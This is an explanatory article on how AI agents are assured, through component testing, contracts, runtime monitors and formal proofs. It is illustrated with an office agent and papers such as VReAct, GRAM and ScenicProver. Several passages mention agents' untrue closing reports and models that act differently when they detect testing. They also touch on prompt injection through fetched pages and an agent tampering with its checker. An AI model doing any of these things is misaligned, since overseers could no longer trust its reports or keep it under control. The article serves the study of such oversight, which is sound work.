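# Modular testing, runtime governance and incremental verification of AI systems

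## The problem and the basic concepts

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system behaves as its makers intend, based on tests, proofs or operating records that an outsider could inspect. Makers of aircraft and microprocessors have developed methods for providing it over decades, but these methods fit poorly with AI systems built around large neural networks. Developers train such a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so a reviewer cannot find out what it will do by reading program text. The system may handle the same job differently on two occasions, and it changes often because developers keep introducing new model versions, instructions and tools. A single test of the finished system, the most obvious check, therefore gives weak evidence of how it will behave.

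### Why one test of the whole is weak evidence

Results vary widely between runs for agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, repeating each task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46% of the tasks did not stay in one score band (pass, partial or fail). They also checked 84 recorded passes to see whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the pass, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its closing report was true, and whether the result held on repetition. Only 19 met all four conditions. That count is somewhat strict because it treats a pass as a failure if its grader could not be rerun offline, but instability alone would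 make a single score unreliable. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Running an agent more times lets testers detect smaller improvements, but the number of runs needed rises quickly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, based on ten runs each of six coding-agent configurations at two settings, over 500 tasks. A tester needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of two percentage points in the share of tasks solved at first attempt, and about 36 to detect a gain of one point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. An agent can also succeed at a steady rate while taking different steps each time, so an auditor who has approved the steps of one run can't assume the next run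 will repeat them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time separately from whether it succeeds each time.

A second weakness, which repetition does not fix, is that testers may be drawing the wrong inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an input feature that triggers bad behaviour and appears with probability at most ε in testing but at least δ in use, where δ is much larger. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and δ is 1 in 20, testers who try 1,000 inputs will miss the trigger about nine times in ten, but users will encounter it often.

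The cause can be an ordinary change in conditions. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) cites networks for spotting polyps in medical images whose detection rates dropped when the hospital or the lighting changed. The cause can also be a model's ability to distinguish test settings from real use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now do this more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. For a model that behaves badly only when it classifies the situation as real, ε is close to zero by construction, and adding tests of the same kind barely helps.

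### Three responses, and an example

One response is to build the system from components, which are parts with a defined input and output that can run without the rest, and to test each separately. Assurance would then mean that results about the components, plus stated assumptions about how they fit together (their contracts), support a conclusion about the whole system. The second is to add a runtime governance layer, which is software outside the AI model that checks each proposed action and can allow, block, change or escalate it. Assurance would then mean that actions of a certain kind do not take effect, whatever the model proposes. The third is to verify the system at every step of construction and after every change, reusing earlier work where it still applies. Assurance would then mean that the evidence concerns the version actually running.

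Engineers can use these methods together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so for self-driving cars and drones. In its design, the neural parts have explicit interfaces, tests and proofs are stated over those interfaces, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something goes wrong.

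An everyday example is a company that gives its staff an office agent that can read customer records, fetch web pages and send email. A clerk asks the agent to answer a complaint. It looks up the customer, checks a supplier's page for a delivery date, and writes the reply. The company's one rule is that restricted data must not leave the company. Reading records and sending email are both part of the job, so neither action is suspect in itself. A fetched page may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The reply also properly contains some of the customer's own details, so somebody has to define "restricted" and "leave" before anyone can check whether the agent follows the rule.

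### Testing and formal verification

Settling it produces a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. A specification applies to a trace, the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run. For the office agent, a short trace might be: request received, record opened, page fetched, email sent to a particular address with a particular text.

Testing means running the system, collecting a finite number of traces and comparing them with the specification. The results strictly cover only those runs, and any conclusion beyond them is a statistical inference. Formal verification is a mathematical argument about every trace that a model of the system can produce, where "model" means a mathematical description, not an AI model. Model checking, one common form, checks whether a property φ holds on all executions of a description S, written S ⊨ φ. For the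 office agent, a tester might send ten thousand messages through the email component and look for a bad one, while a verifier would try to show from the component's code that no message can reach the network without passing the recipient check.

Authors use "verification" in different senses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, uses the term for any method of assessing whether a system meets its specification, including red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make it misbehave. Validation, in the usual engineering sense, means checking whether the specification itself is right. A formal proof of compliance can't establish that. If the company forgot to list credit ratings as restricted, a system proven to comply can still disclose them.

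A formal verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound, so in practice sound verifiers are compared by how many true properties they prove and how fast. Unsoundness is the more serious failure because it can lead to a bad system being certified, whereas incompleteness wastes effort and leads to good systems being rejected.

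No automatic procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it always obeys a given set of rules, if the rules meet two conditions. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, treats an agent as a program that alternates between acting and perceiving, and a rule set as the collection of histories that count as good. The rules must forbid something, and after any good history they must leave the agent at least one action that keeps the history good whatever the world does next. (The condition as Jilk prints it lets the right action depend on what happens afterwards, but the proof needs the stronger version.) Some programs then always obey the rules and others do not, so the result follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless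 all programs have that property or none do.

The theorem only rules out a verifier that works for every agent. It still allows proofs about one particular agent, or about a class of agents simple enough to analyse. Jilk's example is an agent that never outputs any action, which is easy to prove harmless. A verifier that accepts any program and always returns an answer has to give up either soundness or completeness. Where people will rely on the answer, it should give up completeness.

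### Safety and liveness

Properties of traces come in two basic kinds, and a property's kind determines what a runtime check can do about it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew the distinction in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no email to an outside address contains restricted data. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every complaint eventually gets an answer.

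Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that is in P, so P can still be satisfied at any point. For example, if P requires that every complaint eventually be answered, a complaint that has waited three years can still be answered later.

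They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the set of executions whose every finite beginning could still continue into P. C is a safety property. Let L contain every execution that is in P or outside C. The executions in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into L. Either it can continue into P, which is part of L, or it cannot, in which case all its continuations lie outside C and therefore in L.

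To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one needs a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of complaints still ahead in the queue.

The difference is starker when monitoring a running system. A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows, so at any point it has only a finite beginning to work from. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives it three possible verdicts: true, false, and a question mark for "not yet known". It can return "false" as soon as a safety property is violated. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) states that safety is easy to monitor and liveness is not. For some properties, a monitor can never reach "true" or "false". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example "s occurs infinitely often", which no finite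 trace can confirm or refute.

Engineers usually work around this by adding a deadline. "Every complaint gets an answer within two working days" is a safety property, because a missed deadline can be observed and can't be undone. If a specification contains only prohibitions and no requirement of this kind, an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing.

The office rule is harder to check when an agent reveals restricted data indirectly. For example, the agent might never quote a customer's restricted credit rating but write more curtly to customers with bad ratings. No single trace can show that the rating affected the tone. One would have to compare the trace with another in which the rating was different and every other input was the same. Non-interference is the strict requirement that nothing leaving the company depends on restricted data. It is a hyperproperty, which means a condition on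 how traces relate to each other. A monitor that reads one trace at a time can check that no email contains a restricted field, but it cannot check non-interference.

### What a proof is about

A proof covers every trace of a mathematical description, which someone has to write. Bollig distinguishes white-box systems, where the description matches the implementation; gray-box systems, where it deliberately omits details; and black-box systems, where no reliable description exists and one can only observe behavior. A large neural network is an odd case. It resembles a white box in that its developers know every number in it exactly, but the company's rule refers to restricted data, and nothing in the numbers shows which of them represent a credit rating.

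The surroundings need describing too. A correct proof that the office agent's email component never sends restricted data to an outside address might rest on the assumption that email is the only way out. But fetching a web page also sends out the page's address, which can have a customer's account number at its end, so the agent could leak restricted data this way even though the proof is correct.

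Jilk considers this the decisive obstacle for physical consequences, and it is a better argument than the one from Rice's theorem. People care about outcomes, and predicting the outcomes of actions requires a model of the world, including the people in it. For the rule "never kill a human", a list of forbidden methods will never be complete, while a ban on causing death moves the whole difficulty to defining "cause". Jilk argues that designs that verify only a tidy logical layer inside the agent prove that its intentions are good but leave out the hard part, which is connecting its actions to their outcomes.

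Zheng and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against trying to prove a large AI model correct in the abstract, and recommend working on interfaces, contracts and generated code, where correctness can at least be stated and independently checked. Whether this answers Jilk's objection probably depends on the case. The exits from an office network are digital and an administrator can list them, so the assumptions behind a proof can be inspected one by one, but no comparable list exists for a robot working among people.

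### Where the methods come from

All three responses predate the AI systems to which they are now applied. In the mid-1970s Susan Owicki and David Gries extended the logic of program proofs to concurrent programs by showing that no step of one program could invalidate the proof of another. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy in 1981, and Cliff Jones in 1983, specified each part of a system by what it assumes about the other parts and what it guarantees in return, an approach now called assume-guarantee reasoning. Runtime verification took its name from a 2001 workshop, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point to its use in aviation and at NASA. Continuous integration, which Extreme Programming made popular in the late 1990s, is the everyday precursor of verification during construction. Each time a programmer submits a change, automated tools test the altered module, rebuild the whole system and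 test that as well.

Proposals to apply such methods to advanced AI followed within a few years. In 2008 Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor" for military robots, and Eliezer Yudkowsky cited the verification of microprocessor designs as a precedent for proofs about AI. In 2013 Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster published a method for verifying the decision-making layer of autonomous systems. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark listed verification among their research priorities for beneficial AI.

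In a paper the following year, Jilk responded to the confident tone of this literature by asking researchers to stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about general AI. The paper also contains an early sketch of a runtime governance layer. Jilk observed that a proof about the agent must be redone after every change to its code, which is a heavy burden when people write proofs by hand. A separate checking program that sees the history and the next proposed action, and passes on only what the rules permit, could stay the same while the agent learned and changed. Jilk noted, however, that every new sensor or actuator would require revising the rules, and that the rules would have to forbid the agent from tampering with the checker.

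*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that present techniques cannot support strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. It lists building systems from smaller verified components as one line of research that might change this.

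## Dividing an AI system into parts that can be tested

An agent already has two parts: a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness chooses the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, stores the results and ends the run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the model's working text, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer for checking and governance. Most of the harness can run without the model, so engineers can test it like any other software.

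### Parts and interfaces

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) follows an over-temperature warning through an agent that manages the power systems of a fleet of driverless vehicles. A goal manager turns the warning into a diagnosis task. The planner, usually a language model, suggests that fast charging in hot weather may have unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching detailed thermal maps, running a simulation, and limiting the vehicle's power if the risk is too high. A verifier compares the suggested cause with known ways the battery can fail. A tool router converts each step into a specific call, and an execution gateway checks the call's parameters and runs the simulation. A supervisor then either authorises the power limit, which operators can reverse, or stops and calls a human. A separate memory component keeps notes on the current case apart from long-term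 records.

Engineers can test these parts separately because typed interfaces fix the format of what may pass between them. The office agent's email component might accept only a message with one recipient address, a subject, a body and a list of attachments. A tester can generate thousands of such messages without running the language model, and the company can replace the model without repeating those tests. But types constrain only the form of a message, so a reply meant for a supplier still passes if it is addressed to a customer.

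### Tests with prepared model responses

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by a team from BMW and Amazon Web Services, adapts the standard kinds of software test to agents. A unit test exercises one component alone, for example by writing something to memory and reading it back, or by trying to open another user's memory. An integration test checks a connection between components, such as whether a question about the weather in Munich leads to a call to the weather tool with "Munich" as the parameter. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, such as a new prompt or model, to check whether the change broke anything.

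In many integration tests, testers replace the model with a mock that returns prepared responses. In one test of a driver assistance agent, the mock supplies the opening of a conversation, in which a scan finds nothing wrong with the car. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test passes if the trace contains a call to the booking tool with the right appointment number and reason, so nobody has to judge the wording of the reply. Testers can also repeat such a test in other languages. For example, a request for events in Munich should trigger the same tool call in English, Chinese or German. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes this kind of relation between runs as a useful foundation for testing agents whose exact output is unpredictable.

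The tests of the driver assistance agent executed 135 of its 136 statements. That is good coverage of the harness, but a mock only shows how the software handles responses that a tester thought of, not how often the real model produces them. Kohl and colleagues also base the benefits they report only on their developers' experience, without comparing projects with and without the method.

Popular open-source agents are mostly far less well tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten of them and identified the harness code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. The developers' own tests executed an average of 44% of its lines, ranging from 5% to 93%. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught only 34% of them. Code that guards tool calls was generally better covered than code that coordinates the agent's work.

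They also built a test generator that respects the contracts between harness components, such as which data must exist before a function runs. It found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. It caught only 43 of 250 historical bugs, but the best rival tool caught 2. All of these bugs were faults in ordinary program code, which developers can find and fix without understanding the neural network. Dai and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reached a similar view after reviewing 157 open-source agent projects. They found that developers mostly check basic functions and restrict high-risk actions, which only partially protects against harmful actions.

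### Tests when the output varies

Testing the model itself is harder because its output varies from run to run. Developers can switch off deliberate randomness by always taking the most likely next word. Even then, the output can vary with how the server groups requests into batches, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out, so a recorded input does not guarantee a repeatable test.

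The usual remedy is to run each test many times and estimate a pass rate. An ordinary software test checks whether f(x) = y. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces this with the condition P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ, meaning that the output satisfies the requirement φ with probability at least θ. A test can then pass, fail or be inconclusive.

Suppose the office agent picks the right customer record in 93 of 100 runs. The Wilson formula, which Bhardwaj uses, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97% for the agent's true success rate. If the company requires 85%, the agent passes because the whole interval is above 85%. If the company requires 90%, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more runs.

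A regression test compares two versions and reports a regression if the new pass rate is lower than the old one by more than a margin δ. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop. That figure fits a case where testers already know the old rate is 90%. If they have to estimate the old rate too, the standard formula gives about 215 runs of each version. At $5 to $15 per run, one regression check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each costs $25,000 to $75,000.

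Testers can reduce the number of runs by using a sequential test, in which they check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This saved 78% of the runs in Bhardwaj's experiments. Testers can also compare the pattern of steps and tool calls in the traces instead of just pass or fail results. This method detected 86% of changes in behaviour in an experiment where pass rates detected none, although an agent that takes a different route has not necessarily become worse. Some tests can run on stored traces at no extra model cost, but those traces come from the old version, so they can't show what a new model would do.

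Testing parts instead of whole tasks may reduce the variation. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems and reports five runs of each of six scenarios. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same outcome every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that broke off without a verdict. Six scenarios are a small sample, but this pattern would be expected if every model decision adds a chance of error.

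### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the company wants evidence that its agent addresses an email to the wrong person in fewer than 1% of cases. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this drops below 5% at n = 299. After about 300 runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

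An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs and therefore not passing the test. A tester who wants to allow one failure has to plan 473 runs.

If an agent passes 300 test cases without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, but that is a weak guarantee for many purposes. At 10,000 emails a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 misdirected emails. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred repetitions of one complaint only bound the failure rate on that complaint. The bound applies to one version of the agent, so a new prompt or model has to be tested again from the start. If developers keep fixing faults and rerunning the same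 300 cases until all of them pass, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. And 300 clean runs of each component do not rule out failures that arise only when the components are combined.

### VReAct: a verifier for each level

The tests described so far take place before the agent starts work. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) builds checks on separate pieces of work into the agent. It starts from ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it decides that it has finished. In ReAct, nothing outside the model can reject its output. *VReAct* adds the V-model, an old software engineering scheme that pairs each design stage with a testing stage.

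Their design has three levels of specification, each with its own verifier:

| Level | What it specifies | What its verifier inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What would count as a satisfactory answer | The final answer |
| Decomposition | The subtasks, their order and the data that passes between them | The combined intermediate results |
| Step | One tool, one argument and the expected type of result | One result |

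A verifier starts with a gate, a fixed piece of program logic that runs without calling a model. An optional judge, a call to a language model, handles questions the gate can't settle. A separate controller enforces the verdicts and limits the number of retries, so every run ends in either an accepted answer or a refusal that names the level that failed. Afoud and Wu say this is not a formal proof, because each check covers one piece of work in one run.

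Their pilot used five four-link questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts. All configurations ran the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The plain ReAct agent and a version with a planner never produced an answer in ten runs each. They hit the step limit or, when the researchers removed it, continued until the provider cut them off. The agent with gates and no planner answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Gates produced eight of the nine corrections that the researchers observed.

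The evidence for this large difference is thin. The second pass repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct runs are four questions counted twice. The version with gates also had three loop controls, one of which stops the agent from repeating the same action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless runs, so nobody can yet credit the improvement to verification. In exploratory runs, larger models finished without help, but some of their answers were fluent and unsupported, and only a judge rejected them.

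The pilot did not include the verifier for the decomposition level. When the researchers added a planner to the agent with gates, correct answers fell from eight in ten to one in ten. One failure illustrates why. The question asked for the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Esparza's birthplace but then named the wrong man as the navigator. Next, it looked for an explorer of the east coast of "the region" found in the previous step, although that step had returned a person. This led it to James Cook. Every step passed its check because each result was of the right type and appeared in the source texts. Simply comparing the type one step produced with the type the next step expected would have caught the error.

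### Architecture or model

Nowaczyk argues that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", because a planner's mistake does little damage if the execution gateway refuses the resulting call. Engineers can also see which part failed and replace it without disturbing the others. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *From Craft to Constitution*. They compare a language model to a processor whose results are only probably right, and have a deterministic program control it as an operating system controls a processor. Developers would measure every revision against a version-controlled benchmark.

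Both works argue for designs without measuring them. Guo and colleagues do cite some evidence that architecture matters a lot. The coding agent SWE-agent scored substantially higher after its developers redesigned its interface to the computer and kept the same model. Their conclusion is still more moderate than Nowaczyk's, since they treat performance as a property of the model and the harness together. The same seems true of reliability. A harness can enforce limits on the form of a call, on permissions and on spending with any model, but whether an answer is true still depends heavily on the model.

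Years earlier, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made a much more ambitious version of the argument. It proposed a large collection of bounded services, whereas many writers on AI safety at the time pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. Separate systems would translate, prove theorems or design aircraft, and each could call on narrower services. Other services would develop new ones, so progress would not require any system to modify itself.

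Drexler argued that a component that predicts which outcomes people would approve of can be tested separately. If the same function is part of an agent with its own goals, the test result is ambiguous because the agent may have a reason to deceive the tester. Drexler also argued that general, self-modifying agents would offer "no compelling value", since customers want particular tasks done and services could do them all. But the report warned that services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that no clear line separates the two.

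The main objection is that general models proved more useful than collections of specialists. One model can now translate, write programs and plan a trip, and people want agents that do all of this. According to Xiong and colleagues, the general-purpose agent OpenClaw gained 3.2 million monthly users within five months of its release. This does not refute everything Drexler said, since OpenClaw is not the self-modifying superintelligence described in his 2019 report. He also expected that a bounded service such as translation might draw on very broad knowledge, and a general model with narrow instructions and two or three tools comes fairly close to that.

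The case for separate testing is weaker when the planner, the writer and the checker are the same model with different instructions, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Afoud and Wu blame this for the weakness of their judges, which were the same small model whose work they were judging. A general model in a narrow role also keeps all its other abilities, and instructions in a fetched web page might trigger them.

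### Parts inside a trained network

It would help if engineers could divide the model too. *Position* (2026), a paper on treating network weights as data, cites evidence that trained networks contain sub-circuits with recognisable functions. But the boundaries between these sub-circuits don't line up with contiguous blocks of weights, so an engineer can't simply cut out a block and test it. Several groups have therefore tried to separate the sub-circuits during training.

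Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. Their method is called GRAM. The affected part of a layer computes

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is a large core that always runs and each other module Eᵢ runs only if its switch mᵢ is 1. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module run, and the virology module always learns from the text. The shared parts learn from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. The knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, and an operator can later switch it off.

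The researchers measure the result as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The benchmark for good removal is data filtering, which means training a separate model without the unwanted text. In a small experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

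A model with 800 million parameters gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and training it took a fifth of the compute needed for five filtered models. When only half the training text had subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia despite labelling errors.

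A ratio of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean the removal was poor, because much of it probably reflects general language ability, which helps with any text and which filtered models also have. The removal also survived an attempt to restore the knowledge with further training on 512 text sequences. That is a modest attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

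*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) recommends enforcing such separation throughout training. Developers would then test whether removing a module takes away a dangerous capability and leaves the others intact. This is only a proposal so far, and most assurance work still treats the model as one unit. One reason is that these modules cannot run alone. The virology module only adds to what the core computes, so a tester has to compare the whole network with and without it. That comparison gives evidence about what the network can no longer do, but does not show that the remaining parts work correctly.

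GRAM's separation has to be built in from the start of training, so it doesn't help with existing models. A clean division may be impossible by any method when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, as work on biological weapons does with vaccine research. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at the scale of the largest models, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Many companies also rent their model over the internet and see only its inputs and outputs, so they have to test it using those.

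## What tested parts prove about the whole

Testing the parts of the office agent shows separately that the record lookup works, the email component works, and the model usually picks the right tool. To conclude anything about the whole agent, somebody also has to write down what each component relies on and check that the others supply it. Contracts are the standard way to do this.

### Contracts and the rule for combining them

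A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A states what a component needs from its inputs and surroundings, and the guarantee G states what the component does when A holds. A trace satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true in that trace. A component satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption in the agent's contract is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit. If the service reports the wrong limit and the agent pays out too much, the agent has still kept its contract. This helps engineers find the part to fix, but any component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. A proof that a component meets its contract is therefore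 of little use until someone shows that the assumption is true.

The simplest rule for combining contracts has two steps. Let P be the property wanted of two components, M₁ and M₂, running together. An engineer first shows that M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and then that M₂ makes A hold:

M₁ ⊨ A → P and M₂ ⊨ A, therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P.

In a longer chain, each component's guarantee must imply the next component's assumption. The first component's assumption is about the outside world, so no component can guarantee it.

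For the office agent, P might be that no email to an outside address contains a restricted field. The email component can refuse any outside message with a field labelled as restricted, and engineers can prove that it does so without running the model. This proves P if restricted data always reaches the email component with its label. The record component can guarantee a label on everything it returns, but the language model then reads the labelled record and writes a reply in free text without the labels, so the assumption fails and P is not proved.

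The company could measure how often this happens and accept a probability instead of a guarantee. It could also redesign the email component to compare each outgoing message with the restricted fields that the agent opened earlier in the run. The new contract would not depend on the model preserving labels, but the comparison would miss paraphrases. The company can find this gap without running the agent, which is a good reason to write contracts even when a full proof isn't feasible.

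The components must also interpret the data they exchange in the same way. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to specify units, coordinate systems and the treatment of unknown values, as well as data types. Otherwise a sensor might send a distance in feet to a braking system that treats it as metres, and the car would brake too late.

### When components depend on each other

The two-step rule covers dependence in one direction, but real components often depend on each other. Suppose one component guarantees x = 1 if y = 1, and another guarantees y = 1 if x = 1. These contracts don't prove that x and y are both 1. If both are 0, neither assumption holds, so both components still keep their contracts.

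For safety properties, induction over time solves the problem, an approach Misra and Chandy used in 1981. Each contract now guarantees that its component behaves correctly at step t + 1 if the other component has behaved correctly up to step t. If both start correctly, neither can be the first to go wrong. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which applies contracts to computer networks, achieves the same effect by including the time t explicitly in the assumptions.

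This argument does not work for liveness properties. Suppose a writing component will eventually finish its draft if a reviewing component eventually comments, and the reviewer will eventually comment if the writer eventually finishes. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts, so there is no first step at which either went wrong. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) avoids this by constructing contracts whose liveness goals can depend on one another, but never circularly.

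### A neural network inside a proof

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply the method to a car that must stop at red lights. In simplified form, their property P is

G(image shows red ⇒ F<3s velocity = 0),

where G means "at every moment" and F<3s means "at some point within three seconds". They divide the system in two. M₁ is the braking system together with the vehicle, and M₂ is a neural network that classifies camera images. The contract for M₁ is that whenever the network's output is "red", the velocity reaches zero within three seconds. That is a statement about control software and physics, for which verification tools already exist.

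The contract for M₂ is much harder to write, because nobody can define exactly which arrays of pixels show a red light. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore group known images into clusters that lie close together and share a label. For a cluster with centre c and radius r, a solver tries to prove

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c),

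meaning that the network gives every image x in the region the same label as the centre. The contract for M₂ collects all the statements of this kind that the solver manages to prove. If M₁ and M₂ satisfy their contracts, and the contracts together imply P, then the car satisfies P.

However, the two contracts imply P only for images inside the proven regions. An image of a red light through a wet windscreen may lie outside all of them, and then the contracts guarantee nothing about what the car does. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is conditional in this way and propose guards that detect such images while the car is driving and trigger a fail-safe action. This is still progress, because a program in the car can check whether each frame lies in a proven region, but it can't check whether the network is right.

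The traffic light is only an illustration, but Păsăreanu and colleagues did run the region analysis on a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, which uses 45 small networks with five input values each. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers, the solver proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. The analysis also found inputs for which a network advised a strong right turn when no manoeuvre was needed, and the system's developers confirmed such errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not report what share of possible inputs the 177 regions cover, so it is hard to judge how often a guard would have to step in. It would probably have to do so very often for camera images, which have 1.8 million input values instead of five.

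### ScenicProver: contracts with probabilities

When a contract can't be proved, it can be assigned a probability of being satisfied. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) is an early version of this idea, and *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a working tool. For each contract, the tool computes a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, at a chosen confidence level c. The bound can come from simulated tests, a proof accepted by the proof checker Lean (in which case p = 1), or an assumption the user enters, such as a manufacturer's specification. *Pacti* (2023), a program for calculating with contracts, works out much of the contract that results from combining the individual contracts.

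If two contracts have bounds p₁ and p₂ at confidence levels c₁ and c₂, their composition has the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 at confidence c₁c₂. Multiplying the confidence levels requires the evidence for one contract to be independent of the evidence for the other, which Vin and colleagues assume throughout.

The first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at least five metres behind the one in front. Radar, laser and camera each estimate the distance, and a filter takes the median of the three. The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. The tool therefore needs simulations only for the remaining conditions.

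| Contract | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance is accurate when radar and laser are within specification | Assumed sensor specifications and Lean proofs | 100% |
| Distance is accurate in other conditions | Simulation | 93.34% |
| Speed reading is accurate | Assumption | 100% |
| Safety filter orders full braking when the car is too close | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumption, to come from outside tests | 99% |

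The conditions that need no testing make up 35% of the cases, which raises the bound for the perception system as a whole to 95.59%. Combining this with the bound for the brakes gives 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459. After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could show with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Without the sensor specifications, the bound was 91.55%, which the method with specifications had already passed after 15 minutes.

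The paper describes the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a monolith. But the figure is calculated from a bound of 92.55% for the perception system, tested in all conditions, minus the same one point for the brakes. The three-point gain therefore comes from separating the conditions that the specifications cover from those they do not. Dividing the car into components made this separation possible, but the comparison does not measure how much that division contributes by itself.

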